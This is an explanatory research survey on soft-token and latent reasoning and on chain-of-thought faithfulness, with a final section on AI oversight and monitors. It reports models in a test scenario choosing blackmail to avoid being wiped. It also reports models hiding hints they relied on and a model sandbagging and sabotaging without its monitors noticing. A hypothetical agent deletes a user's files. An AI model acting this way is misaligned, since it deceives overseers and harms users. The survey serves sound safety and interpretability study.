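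The training data showed only one route per puzzle, so it isn't obvious why the model kept any others. The same six researchers offer an explanation in a second paper, Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Superposition*. It depends on a number μ, which measures how strongly a thought attends to connections that start from the points it contains. Before rescaling, each point's new weight is

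new weight = old weight + μ · (total old weight of the points that lead to it).

If μ is zero, the search never moves beyond the points already reached. If μ is very large, points with many incoming connections crowd out the others, even if the correct route doesn't pass through them.

Training raises μ as long as the correct next point has more incoming connections from explored points than the model's predictions have on average. As μ grows, the model gives more weight to well-connected points, which raises that average. If the correct point has the most incoming connections of all, μ keeps growing. Otherwise, it stops when the two are equal, at a moderate value that leaves several points with comparable weights. The model can't predict which route the training example will show, so putting too much weight on one would increase its loss whenever that route was wrong.

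The proof assumes a simplified network whose first layer already works, but an experiment with an ordinary two-layer model supported its conclusion. Zhu and colleagues estimated μ from the gap in attention scores between connections at the edge of the search and all others. The gap levelled off at around 60 after about 125 passes through the data, and the trained model solved 96.2% of test puzzles.

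### What general models do with a blend of words

Ordinary language models learn to read one word at a time and don't seem to use soft tokens in this way. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models that had not been trained on soft tokens.

The researchers first had QwQ-32B solve competition mathematics problems with soft tokens, each a blend of possible words. At each step, they compared the model's next predictions when it received the whole blend, only the most probable word, or only the second most probable word. Across nearly a million steps, the predictions from the blend were almost always nearly identical to those from the most probable word, and often differed from those from the second by close to the maximum possible amount.

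This is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the blends contained little besides the top word. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) found that QwQ-32B's soft tokens had an average entropy of 0.18 nats, about the same as a blend of two words in a ratio of 96 to 4. An input that is almost entirely "kitchen" should produce nearly the same prediction as "kitchen", even in a model that could use both words.

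A second experiment by Wu and colleagues largely avoids this problem. They chose steps where the two leading words led to very different continuations, and blended 60% of the first word with 40% of the second. At each layer, they used the logit lens to list the blend's ten top-ranked continuations, then counted how many of each separate word's top five were among them. In the first two or three layers, the count rose for both words. After that, the first word's count rose to all five, while the second word's fell, though not to zero, because the two words shared some continuations. Anthropic's researchers saw a similar pattern in Claude's middle layers when they gave it a blend of two countries.

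If each step follows the most probable word in the blend, the next blend will mostly contain continuations of that word, and the other line of reasoning will die out. Wu and colleagues found that the most probable words along a chain of soft tokens resembled the text a model writes when it always picks the most probable word. They were less similar to text from ordinary sampling, which picks words at random in proportion to their probabilities.

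The table gives average scores on eight tests of mathematics, science and programming.

| Model | Most probable word | Ordinary sampling | Soft tokens | Randomized soft tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 71.57 | 78.50 | 72.13 | 79.55 |
| QwQ-32B | 82.64 | 82.35 | 80.06 | 83.04 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 76.85 | 82.99 | 79.21 | 83.41 |

Plain soft tokens did worse than sampling on all three models. On the first model, whose reasoning was distilled from DeepSeek-R1, they scored about the same as always picking the most probable word. But following the most probable word can't fully explain why soft tokens did worse, because on QwQ-32B always picking that word did slightly better than sampling, and soft tokens did worse than both.

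Three of the published averages also don't match the individual scores. Recalculating gives 71.50 instead of 72.13 for soft tokens on the first model, and 83.63 and 84.62 for randomized soft tokens on the other two models. The ranking of soft tokens against sampling stays the same.

### Adding randomness

The last column of the table shows a remedy that Wu and colleagues propose. Before blending the embeddings, they change the weights at random, using a technique called Gumbel-Softmax:

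*y*(*i*) = exp((*g*(*i*) + log *p*(*i*)) / τ) / Σ exp((*g*(*k*) + log *p*(*k*)) / τ)

Here *y*(*i*) is the new weight of word *i*, *p*(*i*) is its original probability, and *g*(*i*) is noise drawn from a Gumbel distribution. The setting τ controls how evenly the weights are spread, and a value near zero gives almost all the weight to one word.

With "kitchen" at 60% and "car" at 40%, "car" gets the larger weight in 40% of draws, just as often as ordinary sampling would choose it. So the method could work by varying which word gets the larger weight, without making the model follow both. It beat ordinary sampling by only 0.4 to 1.1 points on the published averages, and Wu and colleagues chose τ after trying seven values. Another way of randomizing the weights, based on the Dirichlet distribution, beat sampling on only one of the three models. Its blends were either nearly a single word or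 hardly random.

On a set of mathematics problems, smaller models with randomized soft tokens were also more likely to find a correct answer at least once in up to 32 attempts. This shows that the attempts varied more from one to another, but each attempt may still have followed a single line of reasoning.

### Does earlier training on text make the difference?

The proof and the experiments with general models are consistent, because a network can be capable of a parallel search without having learned one. Training only on route puzzles encouraged models to learn this kind of search, while general models had never received blended words as input before the experiments.

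Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested the cases in between by using Coconut to train models on ProsQA, some pretrained on ordinary text and others starting from scratch. They then removed the continuous thoughts to see whether the models needed them.

| Model | Earlier training on text | Correct with thoughts | Correct without |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 135 million parameters | yes | 93.3% | 92.3% |
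| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | yes | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion parameters | yes | 100% | 100% |
| Two-layer model | no | 94.5% | 13.8% |
| Twelve-layer model | no | 91.2% | 34.1% |

The pretrained models hardly needed their continuous thoughts. In GPT-2, the final answer was already the strongest candidate at the first continuous thought, so the model seems to have found the answer while reading the question and then kept it through the later thoughts. In the two-layer model trained from scratch, the correct next step was the strongest candidate at each point, but other possible next steps kept a substantial share.

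Guessing between the two answers would score 50%, so a model that scores 13.8% without thoughts probably often gives an answer that is neither of them. Removing the thoughts may have disrupted how it produces answers, as well as taking away its search. The two groups of models also differ in more than earlier training on text. The models trained from scratch had a simpler set of puzzles, with a vocabulary of only 40 symbols, and a different training schedule.

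Some independent evidence suggests that training on text encourages models to commit to one word. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues gave Pythia-1B equal blends of random words and measured uncertainty about the next word at each layer. The uncertainty dropped sharply in the last layers of the trained model but stayed high in a copy with random parameters. The drop developed gradually during training.

But a model could be certain of the next word and still represent more than one possibility. If it represented both the kitchen and the car, for example, it could be certain that the next word was "the", and tests based on the next word would miss these alternatives. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also point out that real soft tokens often blend options such as two kinds of bracket, which are unrelated to rival lines of reasoning. They suggest that useful alternatives would have to be whole strategies.

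The network's width (how many numbers each activation contains) also mattered. Of two models with about 15 million parameters each, one with two layers and 768 numbers per activation scored 96.0%, while one with twelve layers and 320 numbers per activation scored 72.4%. Models with a width of 64 or less never scored above 68.3%, however many layers they had. The proof by Zhu and colleagues suggests a reason, since it gives every point its own direction and so needs activations wide enough to fit them all.

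### When a search pattern isn't a search

Finding several candidates in a continuous thought doesn't show that the model uses them, and the same is true of concepts found in ordinary activations. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues (2026) trained a control version of GPT-2 through the same stages as Coconut, but replaced the continuous thoughts with fixed, learned inputs, so that no thought fed into the next. The control showed the same search-like pattern, with the correct points gaining probability at later steps. The pattern therefore can't be evidence that feeding thoughts back produces a search.

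When Aswal and colleagues removed the thoughts from their Coconut model, its accuracy barely changed on route puzzles (98.0% with them and 97.8% without) but fell from 35.7% to 7.7% on school arithmetic problems. All the models they tested had earlier training on text, so their results agree with those of Rizvi-Martel and colleagues and don't show what models trained from scratch do.

Arithmetic is therefore a better place to look for alternatives that a pretrained model actually uses. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) looked for them in GPT-2 in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*. They adjusted Coconut's training so that the model could do the first few steps in vectors and write out the rest. They then sampled 100 continuations from each starting point and counted the different next steps and final answers. For comparison, another model wrote its first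 steps in words.

| | First step in vectors | First step in words | Five steps in vectors | Five steps in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different next steps (average) | 18.75 | 3.68 | 15.84 | 1.27 |
| At least one correct answer in 100 | 82.3% | 62.2% | 69.1% | 44.1% |
| Most common answer correct | 44.2% | 44.1% | 39.4% | 43.6% |

A continuous thought left many more continuations open than a written step did, and these included the correct answer more often. The number of different next steps rose slightly after the second thought and then fell. Cui and colleagues conclude that the model drops some candidates, whereas a full search would keep accumulating them.

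But the comparison favours vectors, because the written steps always used the most probable words, which removed the alternatives. A fairer comparison would sample those steps too. A vague vector would also produce many different continuations, even if it didn't represent any of them distinctly. In the last row, the most common answer was no more accurate after one step in vectors and less accurate after five, which suggests that the model couldn't make good use of the extra candidates.

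Training can make a model depend more on its continuous thoughts, but it may also leave the model with fewer alternatives. CoLaR, which trains each thought to match a compressed piece of a written solution, made GPT-2 rely heavily on its thoughts. But the model gave an average of only 3.21 different final answers in 100 attempts, compared with 15.84 for the adjusted Coconut. The trade-off was less clear in Llama 3.2 1B, which averaged 7.63 different answers with CoLaR and 6.39 with CODI, a method with looser training targets. *MUX* (2026) proposes training continuous thoughts on targets that are tied to written reasoning but still allow a parallel search.

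## Does the written chain of thought show the alternatives the model used?

Suppose a model reads that the keys are in the kitchen or in the car, and that both places are locked. When asked whether Sam has to unlock something to get the keys, it writes, "The kitchen is locked, so Sam has to unlock it," and answers yes. The answer is right, but the written reasoning never mentions the car.

The model may have overlooked the car, in which case it reasoned badly but its text accurately reflects what it did. Or its reasoning may have been sound and the text incomplete, because it worked out inside the network that the car is locked too but didn't write this down. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) showed that recent models can do useful computation that leaves no trace in what they write.

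A fuller chain of thought can also mislead readers into assuming that the model checked every alternative it mentions. If the model writes, "The kitchen is locked and so is the car, so yes," it may have settled on yes after the kitchen and mentioned the car only because such answers usually cover everything in the question.

Researchers use the word "faithfulness" for the degree to which a chain of thought reflects the computation that produced the answer.

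| | Text mentions the car | Text doesn't mention the car |
|---|---|---|
| The car affected the answer | Faithful | Unfaithful, because a case is missing from the text |
| The car didn't affect the answer | Unfaithful, because the text lists a case that made no difference | Faithful, but the model overlooked a case |

Nobody can tell the two entries in a column apart by reading, because the model may have written the same words in both cases. An experimenter has to change a detail, either in the prompt or only in the text the model has written, and see whether the answer changes. For example, if the car is unlocked, the correct answer becomes "not necessarily".

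| What the model does with the car | Answer if the prompt says the car is unlocked | Answer if only the model's text says so |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooks it | yes | (no sentence to change) |
| Weighs it without writing about it | not necessarily | (no sentence to change) |
| Lists it without using it | yes | yes |
| Uses it, but doesn't rely on the sentence | not necessarily | yes |
| Relies on the sentence | not necessarily | not necessarily |

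In the fourth row, the model gets the fact about the car from the prompt, and the sentence only reports it. The text is then faithful, although deleting the sentence would make no difference.

Neither change gives a perfect test. A model might take the car into account only when its lock state differs from the kitchen's, because the difference makes it more noticeable. A model may also check "the car is unlocked" in its own text against the prompt, correct the mistake and answer yes, which is the same answer it would give if it had never used the sentence.

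### Cutting the text short

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues stopped a chain of thought partway through and asked the model for its answer immediately. If restoring more of the text no longer changes the answer, the rest was probably post-hoc, meaning the model wrote it after the answer was already settled.

Stopping a model partway through its chain of thought and having it answer can reveal a case that it took into account without writing about it. Suppose the car is unlocked and the model is stopped after "The kitchen is locked". If it already answers "not necessarily", it has probably taken the car into account. If it answers "yes", it may have missed the car or not reached it yet.

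Lanham and colleagues warned that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful and that other reasoning can be unfaithful. Their test is especially hard to interpret in its most extreme version, which removes the whole chain of thought. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that when models had strong beliefs about a question, they mostly gave the same answer with and without a chain of thought. Unfaithful reasoning was more common when their beliefs were weak.

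In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) combined early answers with a probe, a small classifier that predicts a model's final answer from its activations. They studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, two open reasoning models from 2025, on multiple-choice questions. They also used another language model to judge whether the text so far indicated an answer.

On MMLU-Redux, whose questions mostly test recall, the probe and the early answers predicted the final answer accurately from the start, well before the text indicated it. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, predictions from the probe, the early answers and the text all started near chance and improved gradually. So on hard questions, the text seems to develop along with the answer.

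When asked what people meant by "New World Order", R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times. The probe's confidence in option B stayed above 90% throughout, so the alternatives R1 listed seem to have made no difference. On a question about Python, however, R1 first favoured the answer that fits Python 2. At step 38 it considered how Python 3 differs, and both its text and the probe's prediction changed.

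Going through the options may be useful even when confidence stays steady, because it could catch a mistake. For R1 on MMLU, such checks seem to have mattered only occasionally. Taking the probe's answer as soon as its confidence reached 95% kept 97% of the original accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens.

Boppana and colleagues also argue that changes of course in the text, such as backtracking, usually reflect real uncertainty. In 215 of 522 responses on MMLU, the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. These responses contained about 2 changes of course per 100 steps, compared with 4.5 in the others. That supports the argument, but such changes were still almost half as common when the answer seemed settled. They also didn't consistently coincide with shifts in the probe's prediction.

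### Decisions before the first word

A probe may predict a model's decision even before the model starts to reason in writing. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied two small open models that had to decide whether to call a tool, such as a function that changes the volume. A probe predicted the decision from activations just before the first word of reasoning, scoring above 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

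However, the prompt largely determines whether a tool would be useful, so the probe may have detected features of the prompt instead of a decision. Esakkiraja and colleagues therefore shifted the activations along the direction that separated the two decisions. The strongest shift reversed 11% to 79% of decisions when the models reasoned in writing, while shifting along a direction from an unrelated task reversed none.

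In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't play the song. With the shift applied, it still wrote that the tool didn't match the request, but then concluded that the right action was to set the volume to 100. The model raised the correct alternative and dropped it without a good reason. But Esakkiraja and colleagues kept applying the shift while the model wrote, so the example doesn't show that a decision made in advance controlled the reasoning.

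*Why2Speak* (2026) reports different timing for a model that chooses whether to act or abstain. For the first three quarters of the model's reasoning, a probe scored only 0.64 to 0.68, close to the 0.63 from a comparison based on text alone. At the end of the reasoning, the probe's score rose to 0.976. But a late probe may only pick up what the model has already written, so it can't show that the model had the stated reason before writing it.

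### Changing one step

When the listed cases all support the same answer, deleting one is a poor test of whether the model used it. If the kitchen and the car are both locked, the answer to whether Sam has to unlock something is yes with or without the sentence about the car, even if the model relied on that sentence. The test has to change the sentence into a counterexample, because one counterexample is enough to show that Sam doesn't *have* to unlock anything.

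Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, altered individual steps in mathematical solutions by slightly changing the numbers in them. A step may seem unimportant only because earlier steps already support the answer, so they repeated the test with the earlier steps altered as well. Their score averages the two effects:

score = ½ × ( |*P*(1,1) − *P*(1,0)| + |*P*(0,1) − *P*(0,0)| )

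*P* is the probability that the model gives its original answer. The first number in brackets is 1 if the earlier steps are intact and 0 if they are altered, and the second number indicates the same for the step being tested. Suppose altering that step lowers the probability from 98% to 97% when the earlier steps are intact, and from 60% to 30% when they are altered. The score is the average of the two drops, (0.01 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.155.

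Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it has very little effect, using a threshold of 0.005. On the MATH benchmark, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Removing half of Nemotron's steps, starting with the lowest scores, largely preserved its accuracy.

The problem therefore persists in models from 2026, but a low score has more than one explanation. A model may ignore a step, or it may detect the altered number and recalculate from the question. Most of the low-scoring steps were intermediate calculations, and changing a number in one is very different from adding or removing a possibility. The percentages don't measure how often a model lists a case without using it.

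Models may also disregard text that they would not have written themselves. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues tested this in *Thought Branches* (2025), using a scenario where an AI email assistant learns that an executive plans to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose him. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, for example by expressing doubt or raising other options.

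Handwritten sentences and sentences taken from other chains of thought hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. So even if a handwritten sentence about the car has no effect, the model may still have used the car in its own reasoning.

### Letting the model continue many times

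In resampling, the experimenter returns to the point just before a sentence and has the model continue many times, so the experimenter doesn't have to write the alternatives. The continuations that make the same point as the original sentence are then compared with those that make a different one.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, generated 100 continuations for each sentence and defined its importance as

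importance = *D*( answers after a different sentence ‖ answers after the original sentence )

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of answer probabilities are the same and grows as they become more different. Suppose the car is unlocked and a model answers "not necessarily" 90% of the time after mentioning it, but only 20% of the time after writing something else. The importance of mentioning the car is 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.1), or about 1.36.

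They applied this to 20 solutions by R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, covering ten difficult mathematics problems. Sentences that made a plan or expressed uncertainty mattered more than calculations. When they cut the text short instead, calculations seemed to matter most. A plan such as "check each place in turn" doesn't contain the answer, so it may not help a model that has to answer immediately, but it makes the model more likely to get to the car later. Cutting the text short therefore underestimates the importance of sentences that lead a model to consider other cases. The sample is small, and most of it comes from one medium-sized model.

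A model may also raise the same idea again after the experimenter has replaced it. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled each time the idea reappeared, until it stayed out of the text. In the blackmail scenario, sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and the outcomes with and without them diverged by only 0.001 to 0.003. For a choice between two equally likely actions, that is a shift of less than four percentage points. So although the models gave self-preservation as a reason, writing it down made almost no difference to what they did.

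Resampling measures the effect of *writing* about a case. If a model answers "not necessarily" just as often when its text omits the unlocked car, it is probably using the car without mentioning it. If mentioning the car doesn't make it answer yes less often, the mention has no effect. But if both places are locked, so the answer is yes in every continuation, resampling can't distinguish these explanations.

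### Hints that never appear in the text

To show that a model used something it didn't mention, researchers need to know what it used, so they usually put a hint in the prompt, such as "A professor thinks the answer is B." If the hint changes the answer but the chain of thought doesn't mention the hint, the text has left out a cause of the answer. Turpin and colleagues established this kind of test in 2023 with biased prompts.

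Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models this way in 2025. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports their results: when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young tested 12 open models with the same six kinds of hint on 498 multiple-choice questions. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models least often acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%), followed by hints that encouraged them to agree with someone (53.9%).

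The exact figures depend on how researchers define an acknowledgement and which text they read. Young reports that three methods of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) found that when models followed a hint, the explanation in the final answer left it out more than half the time. In 11.8% of cases, neither that explanation nor the chain of thought mentioned the hint.

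A hint may affect the answer through the written reasoning even when the reasoning doesn't mention it. Macar and colleagues took 40 questions on which a hint had made R1-Distill-Qwen-14B more likely to give a wrong answer, and chose one response to each that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then removed the hint from the prompt, kept the first part of the response, and had the model continue it 100 times. The more of the original text they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had influenced many small steps in the response, and those steps were enough to lead the model to the wrong answer without the hint in the prompt.

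Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", as opposed to a story the model makes up after deciding. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) likewise argues against rejecting written reasoning just because it may be unfaithful, since a hint the model doesn't mention can still affect the answer through what the model writes.

The same experiment suggests how a hint could make a model miss an alternative. The word "Wait", which often comes just before a model reconsiders, appeared 30% less often when there was a hint. A hint that the keys are in the kitchen might stop a model from considering the car. Its chain of thought would then accurately leave out the car, but it wouldn't show that the hint was the reason.

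The rates at which models acknowledge hints don't measure how often they leave out possibilities. A hint is an outside influence, and a model trained to justify its answers may have learned not to cite it, but it has no obvious reason to avoid mentioning the car. Acknowledgement also depends on whether the hint helps. Young describes work by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

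### Asking a question and its converse

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithfulness without adding hints. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions whose correct answers must be opposite, such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?". They asked each of 15 models every question ten times.

A pair counted as unfaithful only if the model scored at least 50 percentage points higher on one question than on the other. The model also had to lean towards yes or no on questions of that type, and its lower score had to be on the question whose correct answer went against that tendency.

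| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking | 0.04% |

For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, with the explanation that India is in the northern hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it usually answered no again, this time with the explanation that the comparison makes no sense for places on different continents. Each explanation looks plausible, but the model can't have been following one consistent rule.

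Another explanation, which Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge, is that different wording may lead a model to recall different facts. In about half of the unfaithful pairs, the only change they found was in the facts, such as a film's release date. But in a typical model with enough pairs to analyse, 18% of the unfaithful pairs involved different arguments based on the same facts, and differences in recall can't explain those.

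Claude 3.7 Sonnet was slightly less faithful when it could use 64,000 thinking tokens than when it could use 1,024. It left at least one of its ten answers open on 27.1% of questions with the smaller limit and on 6.5% with the larger one. Arcuschin and colleagues found that on some questions the extra thinking led it to make up reasons for answering yes or no.

Paired questions reveal contradictions, but a model that misses the same case every time doesn't contradict itself. Suppose the car is unlocked and the model always overlooks it. The model will wrongly answer yes when asked whether Sam has to unlock something, and wrongly answer no when asked whether Sam could get the keys without unlocking anything.

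### What about missing cases?

Very little of this research concerns possibilities that a text omits. The options in a multiple-choice question are rival answers printed in the prompt, not situations that the premises leave open, and hints and altered numbers resemble such situations even less. The small reasoning models that Khalid and colleagues tested wrote about fewer of the available paths as problems grew, but nobody checked whether the missing paths had influenced the models' answers.

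The closest example is from the mathematics problems that Arcuschin and colleagues also studied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking turned off, was asked to find every positive whole number *n* for which 2*aⁿ* + 3*bⁿ* = 4*cⁿ* has a solution in positive whole numbers. It correctly answered that only *n* = 1 works. For *n* = 2, it tried only one set of values, which failed. It then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" had ruled out every *n* of 2 or more.

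The text shows one failed attempt out of infinitely many possible attempts. When asked in a separate conversation, the same model recognized that the step was invalid, so Arcuschin and colleagues treat the step as an unfaithful shortcut. But the model may have guessed the answer or reached it by computation that it didn't write down. If it guessed, it left out the other cases, and the unfaithful part of the text is the claim that it examined them.

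No published study seems to have combined a test of illusory inference with a test of faithfulness. Illusory problems would suit such a study because overlooking a case changes the answer. For example, in the card game that illustrates the erotetic theory, most people who learn that Sally has a king conclude that Mary must have an ace, and ignore the alternative in which John has a queen.

| Answer | Text mentions John's alternative | Text doesn't mention it |
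|---|---|---|
| Mary must have an ace | Listed without effect, or wrongly ruled out | Probably overlooked |
| Mary need not have an ace | Probably used | Probably weighed without writing |

A model could also reach the correct answer by rejecting every conclusion that contains "must". The experiment therefore needs a control problem in which Mary has an ace in both alternatives, so she must have one. A model that rejects every "must" would get the control wrong, while a model that had weighed both alternatives would get both problems right.

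The researchers could then resample from the point where John's alternative appears or drops out. If the model had overlooked the alternative, continuations that mention it should contain fewer fallacies. If the model had already considered and rejected it without writing about it, mentioning it should help less.

A model may mention John's alternative and still reach the wrong answer. For example, it might write, "Sally has a king, so the alternative with Mary's ace and a king must be the true one." The erotetic theory predicts this mistake, and the sentence may accurately describe the model's reasoning. Resampling the sentence would show whether the answer depends on it. If the model reaches the same wrong answer without writing anything similar, it probably discarded John's alternative before it wrote the original sentence.

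Each problem would need new subject matter and many runs. The researchers would also need models whose full chain of thought is available, because a summary may leave out a case that was in the original text.

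## What do missed alternatives mean for oversight?

A chain of thought can faithfully report reasoning that missed a possibility, and an overseer who reads it may find nothing wrong. Suppose an AI agent manages a company's user accounts and sees a login to Dana's account from Lisbon. Someone may have stolen her password, or Dana may be travelling. The agent writes, "An intruder is using Dana's account, so I should lock it and delete the files from this session." But Dana is travelling, and she loses a day's work when the agent deletes her files.

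If the agent treated its first guess, that there was an intruder, as a fact, everything it wrote next depends on that guess. The text is coherent and shows no hesitation that might lead a reader to question it. *RAudit* (2026), which tested automated audits of reasoning, describes a similar limit. An audit can detect a conclusion that doesn't fit the reasoning, but it can't correct reasoning that is coherent and biased throughout.

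An agent can misread an instruction in the same way. "Don't delete the logs and the backups" normally means that both must stay, but it can also mean "don't delete both". An agent that considers only the second meaning may write, "The backups will stay, so I can delete the logs." A careful reader can work out which meaning the agent chose, but the agent's sentence gives no sign that the instruction had another.

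These examples are hypothetical. Researchers have measured missed cases mainly in puzzles, which don't show how often agents make such mistakes in ordinary work.

### What monitors look for

People can't read everything that AI agents write, so developers use other language models as monitors. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor as an automated system that reads a model's chain of thought, along with other relevant information, and flags suspicious or potentially harmful behaviour. The position paper has about forty authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations.

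"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" gives two reasons to expect a chain of thought to reveal an intention to misbehave. The first is that a model can do only so much reasoning in its layers before it has to write something down, so a long and difficult plan has to pass through the text. The second is that models tend to write their reasoning down even when they don't need to.

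Neither reason helps with a missed alternative. An agent that overlooks Dana's trip has done less reasoning than it should have, so it has less to write. Its tendency to write down its thoughts doesn't help either, because it never thought of the trip. At best, a monitor can think of the trip itself by looking at the login record, so it needs that record as well as the agent's text. In *Beyond Content Safety*, a 2026 paper on monitoring reasoning errors, the monitor receives the original problem, any background and all the steps so far, and it checks each step while the other model is still working. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites work by Algaba and colleagues on how well a reader can predict whether a model's answer is correct. How much the chain of thought helped depended substantially on whether the reader could see the prompt and how capable the reader was.

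Korbak and colleagues warned that monitoring could stop working if developers scaled up reinforcement learning, trained models on how their reasoning looks, or adopted architectures that reason without text. They recommended that developers measure monitorability and publish the results. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes indicators for five conditions that monitoring depends on, one of which is that complex reasoning requires a chain of thought.

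### Hiding a thought and never having it

OpenAI's *Safety overview* of GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall.

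OpenAI says these findings are largely based on adversarial tests. But Astra's system card also reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the card's explanation that the chain of thought contains less incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour.

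These tests therefore measure whether a monitor can detect something the model did wrong. If a model computes a thought but hides it by leaving it out of the text, a monitor might recover it from the activations. If the agent never thought of Dana's trip, there is no such thought to recover. A model could write down every bad intention it had, score perfectly on these tests, and still overlook the trip.

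Astra's lower monitorability makes gaps in its written reasoning harder to interpret, because a model that writes down less of its reasoning may have considered a case without mentioning it. Lower monitorability does not show that Astra overlooks more possibilities than Sol.

Looped transformers, which pass their activations through the same layers several times, could add to this difficulty. More passes could let a model work out a case and use it without writing it down. Fortune (2026) reported on concerns about Astra's use of this architecture. The safety experts it quoted were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning.

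A monitor can also fail when researchers know that the relevant information is inside the network. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied how three open models reason about security vulnerabilities. Probing and changing the activations provided evidence that the models represented relevant information and that it influenced their answers. Yet a monitor that had the reference answer did no better than always giving the most common verdict. In another study of hints from an authority, the monitor could tell which answers had changed, but seven analyses of the network did not isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. Passing a test of faithfulness therefore doesn't establish that a monitor will notice a missing case.

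The measure that comes closest to detecting a missed alternative is coverage, the degree to which a text contains the reasoning needed to reach its answer. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, proposed having a language model score it. Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C2-Faith*, tested whether such scores are reliable. They took 450 correct solutions to mathematics problems, deleted some of the middle steps, and had three models from 2025 rate the coverage from 0 to 4. For the reference scores, they used GPT-4.1 and showed it the deleted steps.

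| Middle steps deleted | Reference | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.47 | 3.82 | 3.90 | 3.75 |
| 30% | 3.06 | 3.74 | 3.86 | 3.63 |
| 50% | 2.44 | 3.39 | 3.67 | 3.26 |
| 70% | 2.17 | 2.95 | 3.29 | 2.91 |

All three models gave incomplete solutions too much credit. In a typical 13-step solution, the last row corresponds to 6 missing steps. A missing case may be even harder to notice than a missing step, because deleting a step from a calculation leaves a visible jump, while a text that never mentions Dana's trip may have no gap.

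### When the monitor makes the same mistake

A monitor that sees the login record may also think of an intruder first and accept the agent's conclusion. How much this matters depends on whether the two models fail on the same problems. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model draws a certain kind of invalid conclusion on 30% of problems, and that its monitor would find the conclusion convincing on 30% of them. The mistake gets through only when both fail:

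probability that both fail = *p*² + *r* · *p* · (1 − *p*)

Here *p* is 30% and *r* is the correlation between the two models' failures.

| Correlation *r* | Problems on which the mistake gets through | Share of the model's mistakes that the monitor catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent failures) | 9% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 35% |
| 1 (fully shared failures) | 30% | 0% |

The monitor is equally reliable in every row when tested alone, but if it fails on all the same cases as the model, it catches none of the model's mistakes.

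Researchers have measured shared errors, though mostly on general knowledge and problem-solving. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, calculate the similarity of two models as

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

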